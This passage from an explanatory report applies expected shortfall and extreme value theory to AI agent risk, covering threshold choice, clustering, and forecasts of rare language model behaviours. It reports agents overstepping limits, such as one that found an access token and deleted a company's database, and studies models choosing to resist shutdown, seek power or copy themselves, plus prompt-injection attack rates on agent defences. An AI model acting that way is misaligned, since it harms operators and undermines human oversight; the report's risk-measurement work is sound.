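The argument for plain averages is weaker when failures share a cause. Suppose 10,000 firms each run 1,000 tasks a day with agent B. If failures are independent, the firms together have about 100 losses of $1 million a day, or $100 million in total. If one fault instead costs every firm $1 million on one day in 100, the average is the same, but their insurer has to pay $10 billion at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when all agents in a fleet share a model, adding more agents can't reduce the ES of their common risk below a certain minimum. Expected harm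 can in principle include the insurer's collapse in the severity, but the severity of an action then depends on what else goes wrong that day, which a fixed price for each type of action can't reflect.

### Irreversible harm and poor estimates

Others would give the tail extra weight because the worst harm is often irreversible. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) argues that irreversible harm is ethically more serious because it removes any chance of repair or compensation and limits future options. This is a good reason to assign such harm a high severity, as *Ajar* does with its tiers, but a less convincing reason to then weight the tail as well. Irreversible actions can be common, such as the dozens of emails an agent may send each day, and rare harm can be reversed, as when PocketOS got its data back. An operator who raises the severity of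 irreversible actions and also uses a tail measure may count the same concern twice.

A stronger reason is that estimates of how often rare events happen can be badly wrong. Embrechts and colleagues quote a former employee of the British bank HBOS, who said the bank's outside adviser had estimated that a certain event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted an estimate of once in 10,000 years. The event happened a year and a half later. Risks from AI agents may be even harder to estimate, because the agents' models, tools and instructions change. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that VaR and CVaR assume stable distributions and known correlations.

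Plain averaging can account for some of this uncertainty. If an operator's best guess is that an agent destroys a database once in a million actions, but the operator sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected rate is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the best guess. But averaging can't correct for an error in the 10% estimate.

ES provides a margin for such mistakes. Artzner and colleagues showed that a coherent measure, such as ES, equals the highest average loss across a set of scenarios. For ES at 99.9%, the set contains every way of changing the probabilities that makes no outcome more than 1,000 times as likely as estimated. Agent B's loss could then occur in 1 task in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, which gives an average of $10,000, the same as its ES. Agent A's loss could occur on every task, which gives an average of $1,000. An operator could therefore choose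 the level based on how far the estimated probabilities might be too low, using 99.9% for a factor of 1,000 and 97.5% for a factor of 40.

The set has one important gap. If the estimated probability of a deletion is zero, multiplying it by 1,000 still gives zero.

### A hard limit on the probability of catastrophe

An operator can avoid weighing catastrophes against ordinary losses by setting a hard limit on the probability of a catastrophic action, as civil aviation does. If the threshold for catastrophe is a $10 million loss, the operator sets a maximum probability of crossing it. The operator then doesn't have to estimate whether a disaster would cost $20 million or $20 billion, and can't accept a higher probability in exchange for everyday usefulness.

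But such a limit is equivalent to a limit on VaR, so it has the same faults. Capping the probability of losing more than $10 million at 0.1% is the same as requiring a 99.9% VaR of at most $10 million. This doesn't distinguish a $20 million loss from a $20 billion one, so the operator needs several limits, with lower probabilities for larger losses. Also, 1,000 agents can each meet the limit while the group exceeds it. The operator can fix this by setting the limit for a whole fleet over a year instead of for a single action.

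Nagaraj and Lee go further for irreversible harm and argue that only prevention works, because detection and later repair can't make up for it. However, their proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action in time. That assumption may be false where a person must approve every deletion before it runs. Their numerical parameters are also only illustrative.

### When the average is infinite

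Heavy-tailed harm is a problem for all these approaches. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 does some harm, and the chance that this harm exceeds u thousand dollars is 1/√u for u above 1. The average harm per action is then infinite, because larger losses become rarer too slowly to offset their size. If harm has a maximum, the average is finite but depends heavily on that maximum.

| Maximum harm | Expected harm per action | ES at 99.9% | Probability of exceeding $10 million |
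|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2,000 | $2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 trillion | $63,000 | $63 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | 1 in 100,000 |

If losses have no maximum and their average is infinite, expected harm can't be used to show that an agent has improved, because the average stays infinite even if all harmful actions become half as common. Putting extra weight on the tail with expected shortfall (ES) doesn't help, since ES is infinite whenever the average loss is. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extends coherent risk measures to all random variables, but ES is still infinite in this case. The probability of a loss above $10 million does fall by half, so a hard limit on that probability still works.

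Someone who favours expected harm can object that no real loss is infinite, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. That limit makes the average finite, but the average then depends mostly on the limit, which is usually the number people know least about. The Basel rules handle a similar difficulty bluntly, by requiring a bank to use the maximum possible loss if it can't provide an acceptable stress scenario for a risk it can't model.

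Operators can also reduce the maximum loss with backups that an agent can't delete and spending limits that it can't change. Similarly, the worst-case problem in Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model has a finite answer only if prevention removes the largest jumps. For severe harm, it therefore makes sense to start by limiting what the agent can do and the remaining probability of crossing the line. Expected harm is a reasonable guide below that line. ES is useful in between, at a level beyond the agent's ordinary failure rate, and with a tail fitted to the data where the log contains too few failures.

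### Tail measures for language models and agents

Recent work on AI mostly applies expected shortfall (ES) at 95%. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models by their average risk score on their worst 5% of prompts, where the score accumulates risk on a logarithmic scale. This can expose a model that is usually harmless but does very badly on some prompts. But a failure that occurs about once in 100,000 prompts will probably not appear in the test.

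*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can use ES in training. A risk-averse version of RLHF maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses instead of over all of them. If that fraction is 5%, an action that occurs once in a million responses makes up only 1 in 50,000 of the worst responses, even if it is always among them. It is among them only if the reward model gives it a low reward.

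Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, calls expected loss "useful but incomplete" and proposes a risk score for agents that multiplies how uncertain the agent is, how much its beliefs have just changed, and the 95% expected shortfall (ES) of recent losses. The test used daily prices of five large American companies and an index fund from 2021 to 2025, with a language model estimating the state of the market. Each ES was based on 60 trading days, so it averaged losses from only the worst three. The score can miss catastrophic actions because an agent that is completely certain scores zero, however large its possible losses. Dixon also warns that a confident agent with a wrong model can be very dangerous.

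*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on agents. Its system gives each task a risk budget that all its steps share. Before each step, the system samples several possible outputs, uses rules and a language model to estimate how harmful each would be, and averages the highest estimates, giving the very highest more weight. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another. After several failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe reply.

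Pan and colleagues tested this with four main models on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. The table shows the attacks' average success rate when the attacker's instructions were in the user's prompt or in data from a tool.

| Version | Attack in the prompt | Attack in tool data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Average cost instead of tail cost | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Tail cost without extra weight on the very worst | 62.5% | 38.7% |
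| Full system | 45.2% | 29.7% |

Replacing the tail measure with an average removed nearly all the benefit. Part of this may be because the average is a looser check. The average of a set of values is never higher than the average of its highest values, so the same budget would let more steps through. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the version with averages also completed fewer ordinary tasks when there was no attack, 59% compared with 64%.

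The full system still let through 45% of the attacks in prompts, so these experiments concern common failures under attack, not accidents that happen once in a million actions. The sampled outputs would usually not include such a rare accident, and the tail estimate would then be the same as for a safe step.

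## How does extreme value theory estimate events beyond the data?

A log without a catastrophe may still contain hundreds of smaller losses. Extreme value theory (EVT), the branch of statistics that models maxima and values above high thresholds, uses the largest of those losses to estimate how often even larger ones happen. Under fairly general conditions, the tails of very different distributions take the same few shapes, so EVT doesn't require a model of the agent's everyday behaviour.

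### The theorem for maxima

Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent losses that all have the same distribution. Mₙ tends to grow with n, so statisticians subtract a constant bₙ and divide by a positive constant aₙ to keep it in a stable range. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if some choice of these constants leads to a limiting distribution, and the limit isn't a single fixed value, then it must have the form

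P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

where 1 + ξx is positive, apart from a shift and a change of scale in x. This is the generalized extreme value distribution. Its shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

For example, if P(X > u) = e^(−u), subtracting ln n from the maximum Mₙ is enough: P(Mₙ − ln n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)), so ξ is 0. If P(X > u) = 1/u², dividing Mₙ by √n gives P(Mₙ/√n ≤ x) = (1 − 1/(nx²))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−1/x²), so ξ is 0.5. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, the worst loss on a typical day is around 14 with the first tail and around 1,000 with the second. Over 100 days, it rises to about 18 and about 10,000.

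The limit in the theorem doesn't always exist. For example, if P(X > u) = 1/ln u for u above e, the tail shrinks so slowly that no choice of constants works.

### The theorem for exceedances

Daily maxima waste data, since a day with five large losses contributes only one number. The peaks over threshold (POT) method uses every loss above a high threshold u and models the excess, the amount by which the loss is above u. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the excesses:

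P(X − u > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/β) when ξ is zero. Here β is the scale, in the same units as the loss.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to excesses over a high threshold u. *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) states that, as u rises towards the top of the distribution's range, the largest gap between the true distribution of excesses and a GPD with a suitable β shrinks to zero if and only if the maxima have a limiting distribution with the same ξ. For the tail 1/u², the match is exact at every threshold, because P(X > u + x | X > u) = (1 + x/u)^(−2), which is a GPD with ξ = 0.5 and β = u/2.

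Nearly all the common continuous distributions in insurance and risk management meet the condition. For some distributions, the approximation may improve only slowly. The normal distribution has a limiting ξ of zero, but Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that fits to normal data give a negative ξ at any practical threshold.

### What the sign of ξ means

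When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit at u − β/ξ. Running speeds are an example of a quantity with a negative ξ. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) converted 25,244 times by 5,618 male sprinters into speeds and found a ξ of about −0.20. They estimate that the fastest possible 100 metres under current conditions is 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49 seconds. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58.

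When ξ is zero, the tail has no such limit and shrinks roughly exponentially. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) found that the remaining life of people older than 109 follows an exponential distribution. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for people over 110, who live 1.34 more years on average. At that rate, about 47% of people who reach one birthday live to the next, at any age past 110. The model gives a 5% chance that at least one of 566 such people reaches the record age of 122.45 years.

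When ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding a large loss falls roughly as a power of that loss. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil analyse 2,167 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, all above 1 million kroner and the largest 263 million. From the 109 losses above 10 million kroner, they estimate a ξ of 0.50, which means that doubling a large loss makes it about four times rarer. The variance of the losses is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and their average is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

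Every tail with a positive ξ is heavy, but some heavy tails, such as the lognormal's, have a ξ of zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that the tail is light.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an operator has scored a million actions by the money each lost, in thousands of dollars. The operator first has to choose a threshold u, then fit the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the losses above it. If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary losses that don't follow the GPD. If u is too high, few losses are left and the estimates become erratic.

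One aid is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess above each possible threshold v. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, this average is

e(v) = (β + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. The operator looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. With u = 10, β = 5 and ξ = 0.5, the average excess is 10 above a threshold of 10 and 20 above a threshold of 20. With ξ = 0, it is 5 above both. The right-hand end of the plot is erratic because it averages only a few losses.

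A parameter-stability plot shows how the estimate of ξ changes with the threshold. If excesses over u follow a GPD, excesses over any higher threshold v also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(v − u). The estimates should therefore level off once the threshold is high enough. These plots are hard to read because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods of choosing a threshold and find none that is best for every distribution. They tried many of them on 3,311 rainy summer days in Padova, Italy. Fourteen methods related to the GPD gave thresholds from 13.6 to 53 millimetres, leaving 663 to 34 exceedances. Even so, their estimates of the level that rain exceeds about once in 100 years ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Methods that mostly used the Hill estimator, which assumes a positive ξ, gave estimates from 48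 to 348 millimetres. The lowest is plainly too low, since 45 days in the record had more than 48 millimetres of rain.

Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because ordinary behaviour changes gradually into tail behaviour. An operator can still report how the estimate varies between reasonable thresholds. When Einmahl and He did this for sprinters, they estimated a limit of 9.54 seconds from the top 5% of performances, and a median limit of 9.56 seconds over cut-offs from 3% to 7%.

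### Fitting the tail and checking it

Suppose the operator chooses u = 10, or $10,000, and 500 of the million actions exceed it. If yᵢ is the excess of the i-th of these N = 500 losses, maximum likelihood chooses the values of ξ and β that maximise

−N ln β − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/β).

The usual large-sample theory for these estimates holds if ξ is above −0.5. No formula gives the best values, so software searches for them, and it sometimes fails. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, tested packages on simulated samples with about 20 exceedances each. Two packages returned suspiciously many estimates of exactly zero, and many packages could return values of ξ below −1, where the likelihood has no maximum. Running a second package is an easy way to check an estimate.

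The operator then checks the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares the ordered excesses with the values the fitted GPD predicts. Simulated samples from the fitted model show how far the points can deviate from a straight line by chance. Stability plots can't replace this step, because parameters can be stable even when the model fits badly. But the quantile-quantile plot can only test the GPD where there are data, so a good match between $10,000 and $200,000 is weak evidence about losses of $10 million.

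### Computing quantiles and expected shortfall

The probability of a loss above x is the share of actions above the threshold times the GPD's tail:

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the quantile at level q:

x_q = u + (β/ξ) × [(n(1 − q)/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

When ξ is zero, the quantile is u + β ln(N/(n(1 − q))). Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst 1 − q of cases, adds the average excess above the quantile:

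ES_q = x_q + (β + ξ(x_q − u))/(1 − ξ).

All losses are in thousands of dollars. At the 1-in-a-million level, n(1 − q) is 1 and N is 500. If ξ = 0.5 and β = 5, the quantile is 10 + 10 × (√500 − 1), or about 224. The average excess above it is (5 + 0.5 × 214)/0.5, also about 224. Adding this to the quantile gives an ES of about 447. The table shows how much the results depend on ξ when β stays at 5.

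| ξ | 95% interval for ξ | 1-in-a-million quantile | ES at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.27 to −0.13 | 28 | 29 |
| 0 | −0.09 to 0.09 | 41 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 224 | 447 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 905 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 2,505 | Infinite |

A million actions contain, on average, one loss above the 1-in-a-million level, so these quantiles are still at the edge of the data. The 1-in-a-billion quantile is about $76,000 with ξ = 0, $7.1 million with ξ = 0.5 and $226 million with ξ = 0.8.

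### How wide the intervals are

The intervals for ξ in the table come from the estimate's large-sample standard error, (1 + ξ)/√N. For an estimate of 0.5 from 500 exceedances, the standard error is 0.067 and the interval is 0.37 to 0.63. The operator can therefore rule out an exponential tail but can't tell 0.5 from 0.6. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 3,500 exceedances, or 7 million actions at the same rate.

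A higher fitted ξ usually comes with a lower fitted β, because raising either makes large excesses more likely. Allowing for this, the two ends of the interval give 1-in-a-million quantiles of about $141,000 and $369,000, and ES of about $230,000 and $1 million. If the estimate of ξ is 0.8 instead, ES is $1.3 million at one end and $43 million at the other, because ES grows without limit as ξ approaches 1.

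Errors in estimates of high quantiles are lopsided, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is inaccurate. In this example, that interval would run from about $112,000 to $335,000, which is too low at both ends. Statisticians often prefer a profile-likelihood interval. For each possible value of the quantile, they find the best-fitting ξ and β that produce it, and keep the value if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. For the Danish fires, Embrechts and colleagues estimate a 99% ES of 58.2 million kroner, with an interval from 41.6 to 154.7 million. Even these intervals can be inaccurate when there are few exceedances, and *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) discusses corrections for small samples.

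The formula can also estimate the probability of a catastrophic loss, defined here as one above $10 million. With ξ = 0.5 the probability is 1 in 2 billion, and the ends of the interval for ξ give about 1 in 190 million and 1 in 96 billion. After a million actions without such a loss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. The far lower EVT estimates depend on the assumption that catastrophes belong to the same tail as losses of $10,000 to $200,000. The intervals don't include the risk that this assumption is wrong, and they usually leave out uncertainty about the threshold too.

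### Losses that come in clusters

The intervals also assume that the 500 losses are independent, but an agent stuck in a loop may cause 20 of them in a minute. Statisticians measure such clustering with the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The average size of a cluster is 1/θ. Independent losses have θ = 1, and if every loss occurs twice in a row, θ is 0.5. If logs contain τ losses above a high level on average, the chance that a given log contains none is about e^(−θτ).

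If the agent's large losses come in clusters of five, θ is 0.2. The chance of at least one loss above the 1-in-a-million level in a million actions falls from 63% to 18%, but when one happens, several more tend to follow. If the losses in a cluster are nearly identical, the 500 exceedances contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval for an estimated ξ of 0.5 widens to between 0.21 and 0.79.

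The standard remedy is declustering, which keeps only the largest loss in each cluster. According to *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007), this works best when clusters are short and clearly separate, and preferably when they have a physical meaning, as storms do in wave-height records. A single agent task is a similarly natural cluster. But the largest loss in a task may be much smaller than the total. If an agent deletes 200 files one by one, it makes more sense to fit the tail to the total loss per task.

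Declustering fails when dangerous conditions last a long time. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) estimates an extremal index of 0.198 for daily losses on the S&P 500, a stock index of large American companies, from 1961 to 2022. Keeping only one weekday raised the extremal index to between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the day. Keeping the largest movements and dropping any within 20 days of one already kept left 1,155 of 15,605 days, but raised the extremal index to only 0.44. A fault that many copies of an agent share for weeks could cause the same problem.

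Modeling the changing conditions first worked better. Kiriliouk and Zhou predicted each day's volatility from previous days, fitted the tail to what the prediction left unexplained, and combined the two to forecast the 99% quantile of the next day's losses. Losses should exceed a correct forecast about 2.5 times a year. They exceeded these forecasts 2.8 times a year on average and at most 10 times in any year. Without the volatility model, the average was 3.6 and the maximum 29. The method depends on yesterday's volatility being a good guide to today's. An operator of AI agents would need a comparable warning sign, and a new exploit that spreads among agents may not provide one.

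### Changing models and tasks

A POT fit assumes that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones. That assumption can fail badly even over a few years. Kiriliouk and Zhou estimated the 99% quantile of stock market losses from 2000 to 2007, and losses exceeded it 27 times in 2008.

Agents may change much faster than stock markets. If the million logged actions come equally from ten versions of an agent, each version has only about 50 exceedances. For an estimated ξ of 0.5, each version's interval then runs from 0.08 to 0.92. That range includes both a nearly exponential tail and one close to ξ = 1, where the average becomes infinite.

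As a compromise, the operator can use regression instead of fitting each version separately, letting β and ξ depend on variables such as the type of task or the agent's permissions. Belzile and colleagues describe packages that do this, some of which add a penalty to keep the estimates from varying too much. The threshold can vary as well. Such models need a lot of data, so statisticians often set the threshold fairly low. A regression can predict the tail of a new version only if the variables capture how that version differs from the old ones.

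These estimates can be wrong. In June 2021, a heatwave pushed temperatures in much of the American Pacific Northwest above the upper limits that earlier studies had fitted to past records, even though those studies had allowed for climate change. The fitted tails had a negative ξ, so the models gave the heatwave a probability of zero. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) built a model that pools data from 438 weather stations and accounts for drought, greenhouse gases and the tendency of nearby stations to have extreme heat at the same time. When fitted only to data from before 2021, the model gave upper limits high enough to include the heatwave's temperatures at more than 96% of the stations.

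Pooling logs from many companies could likewise reveal losses that no single company has seen. But Zhang and colleagues chose their model after the heatwave, so they already knew which failure it had to fix. An upper limit above the observed temperature also doesn't show that the model gave the event a realistic probability.

### Scores with a maximum

Many evaluations use severity scores instead of losses. If a judge model scores actions from 0 to 100, the scores are bounded, so their ξ can't be positive even if the actual losses have a heavy tail. If the judge gives exactly 100 to some fixed share of actions, the largest score in a long log is almost certainly 100. The limit is then a single value, which the theorem for maxima excludes, and fitting a GPD isn't justified either.

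Logarithmic scores have no maximum, but they change ξ. If losses have the tail 1/u², their natural logarithms have the exponential tail e^(−2s). A fit to the scores would correctly find a ξ of zero, although the ξ of the losses is 0.5. The operator can convert a quantile of the scores back into dollars, but not their ES, because converting an average of logarithms doesn't give the average loss. The Hill estimator uses the logarithms to estimate the ξ of the losses themselves. It averages how far the logarithms of the largest losses lie above the logarithm of the threshold, which gives 0.5 in this example.

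If a log records some losses only as "$1 million or more", the fit can still include them by using the probability of exceeding $1 million in the likelihood, instead of the density at an exact loss. Belzile and Davison describe a similar treatment of rounded measurements. This corrects the count of very large losses, but their sizes remain unknown, so the shape of the tail above $1 million is entirely extrapolated.

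### Kinds of harm that the log doesn't contain

An agent can also cause harm in a way it never has before. Suppose the 500 exceedances are all ordinary mistakes, such as duplicate payments, with ξ = 0 and β = 5. The same agent also deletes a database once in a million actions on average, costing around $10 million each time. 37% of million-action logs contain no deletion. A model fitted to such a log gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ for a $10 million loss, but the true probability is about 10⁻⁶.

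Checks of the fit can't reveal the error, because an exponential tail does describe the ordinary mistakes. The theorem still holds, but it concerns thresholds near the top of the distribution, where only deletions are left, and $10,000 is far below that. A single deletion in the log would be obvious, but one data point isn't enough to estimate a separate tail for deletions.

When statisticians know that extremes have several causes, they can fit a separate model to the extremes from each cause. Similarly, Belzile and Davison use only the summer months of Padova's record to reduce the effect of strong seasonal differences in rainfall. For a cause with no recorded cases, an operator has to start from the actions the agent's permissions allow and use other methods to estimate how likely the agent is to take them.

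### Tipping points

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes one way a heavy tail could stay hidden. A parameter α, such as an AI system's computing resources or the strength of attacks on it, varies at random. Below a critical value c, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a different state, where the loss can be very large. If α stayed below c throughout the period a log covers, every recorded loss is zero, so the loss data can't show how heavy the tail is above c.

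Whether the tail is heavy depends on how the loss changes beyond c. Suppose the loss is proportional to 1/(α − c), so that it is greatest just past the tipping point. Halving the distance between α and c doubles the loss, and α is about half as likely to fall within the shorter distance. The probability of a loss above y is then proportional to 1/y, so ξ is 1 and the average loss is infinite.

If the loss instead grows as α moves further beyond c, its tail depends on how far α can go. A loss proportional to α − c has a tail exactly as heavy as that of α, and if α has a maximum, so does the loss. Perrier's example, a type of tipping point called a fold, belongs to this second case. The system's new state is proportional to √(α − c), so crossing the threshold slightly does little damage. The paper's general theorem mixes assumptions from the two cases. The paper contains no data on AI systems,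 but it does support the claim that a tipping point can produce a heavy tail under some conditions.

Perrier suggests monitoring the parameter α and keeping it away from the critical value c. An operator could also apply POT to α, because a log with no losses may still contain many values of α that came close to c. The operator would need to know the value of c and which quantity α represents, and Perrier says the choice of quantity is still debated in AI safety.

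## How accurate are extreme value forecasts for AI systems?

Most tests of EVT on AI models forecast how likely a model is to misbehave, not how much damage it would do. The best-known test is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly at Anthropic. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions, so the team asks whether a small test without a failure can still predict failures in a much larger deployment.

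### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled output shows a specified behaviour. A single output shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, so two queries may both draw a refusal in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10 million. The first query is a near miss, which provides information about the tail of the distribution.

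They convert each probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 1 in a million scores −2.6, 1 in 1,000 scores −1.9, 50% scores 0.4 and 99% scores 4.6. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a higher score than ψ, the method assumes that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits a straight line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it to rarer queries. A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method amounts to using a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for ψ with the shape ξ fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice by analogy with how a language model's error falls as its training grows, but the analogy doesn't prove that the tail is exponential.

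Suppose that 1 in 100 evaluation queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If this straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

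The line gives three forecasts. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the figures just given. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which comes from reading the same line in the other direction. In the example, 1 query in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

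1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high when no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### Results on misuse

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer to each. The target behaviour was usually one fixed sentence, because a language model's output probabilities give the chance of an exact sentence without sampling. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that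 −ln p is log-normal.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten and the factor it corresponds to.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 (47 times) | 2.37 (235 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 (6 times) | 3.66 (4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.29 (19 times) | 2.52 (330 times) |

The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Underestimates matter because they make a model look safer than it is. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly improved the log-normal fit, because most of its data come from ordinary queries.

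A 47-fold error is still large. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a hundredfold on average to produce the errors in the table. But many of the probabilities were tiny, because a model rarely writes any one exact sentence, and a 47-fold error matters little if the true probability is 1 in a billion.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times each, and an answer counted if it contained a keyword from the correct instructions anywhere. Deployment meant at most 10,000 queries. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of 3, when assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the evaluation set. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the evaluation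 set but above it in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

The forecasts were less useful when Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether an automated attacker should spend its budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed more than a hundredfold.

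*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a simpler forecast. If a share F(τ) of evaluation queries has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. This formula works for risk levels that some evaluation queries exceeded. But if F is taken directly from the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1 above the highest observed risk, so the forecast probability of anything worse is zero. The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, 7,725 in total, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and paraphrases of one question are not independent.

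### Misaligned actions as two-option questions

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to that of an agent. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. The prompts were ordinary instructions, not attacks. The researchers then asked the model 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option.

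For worst-query risk, which here means the risk under the worst system prompt, the line had an average log error of 0.06 and the log-normal fit had 0.12. Many of these questions were easy to forecast because some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. Where none had, the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit. For forecasts of how often a system prompt would push the probability above 50%, the line's error was 1.05 and the log-normal fit's was 4.10. On random sets of ten questions, the two methods forecast worst-query risk about equally well.

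The main weakness is that the experiment didn't measure any actions. The model only had to choose between two written options, whereas a real agent has to think of the harmful action, find the means to carry it out and persist over several steps. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had to look for an access token first. A model's answer about shutdown is also weak evidence of what it would do during a task. The experiment does show that the line can forecast answers under ordinary system prompts.

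### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out why such forecasts miss. They write the error in the forecast of the highest deployment score, forecast minus actual, as

error ≈ T + C − G,

where T is noise, C comes from curvature of the tail, and G comes from a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

Forecasts are noisy even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from scale. With 44 evaluation inputs, 891 deployment inputs and a line through the top ten scores, the root-mean-square error is about 3.2 units, where one unit is the rise in score between one input and another that is e times rarer. A typical error is therefore equivalent to getting the worst case's rarity wrong by a factor of about 25. The usual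 way of placing the points on the plot also makes the line too steep on average, which tends to make forecasts too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated worst-query risk more often than they underestimated it.

If the tail is heavier than exponential, the actual scores curve above the line and the forecast is too low. If the tail is lighter, the forecast is too high. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the noise but includes more of the curve, which is the same trade-off as in choosing a threshold for POT.

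If the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of input, the forecast will be too low. Suppose 0.32% of prompts are unusually effective attacks. A set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to it describes only ordinary prompts. The fit to an agent's ordinary mistakes had the same problem, and it put the probability of a database deletion at 10⁻⁸⁷¹. A GPD can correct for curvature because its shape can vary, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it contains no more information about untested inputs than the straight line does.

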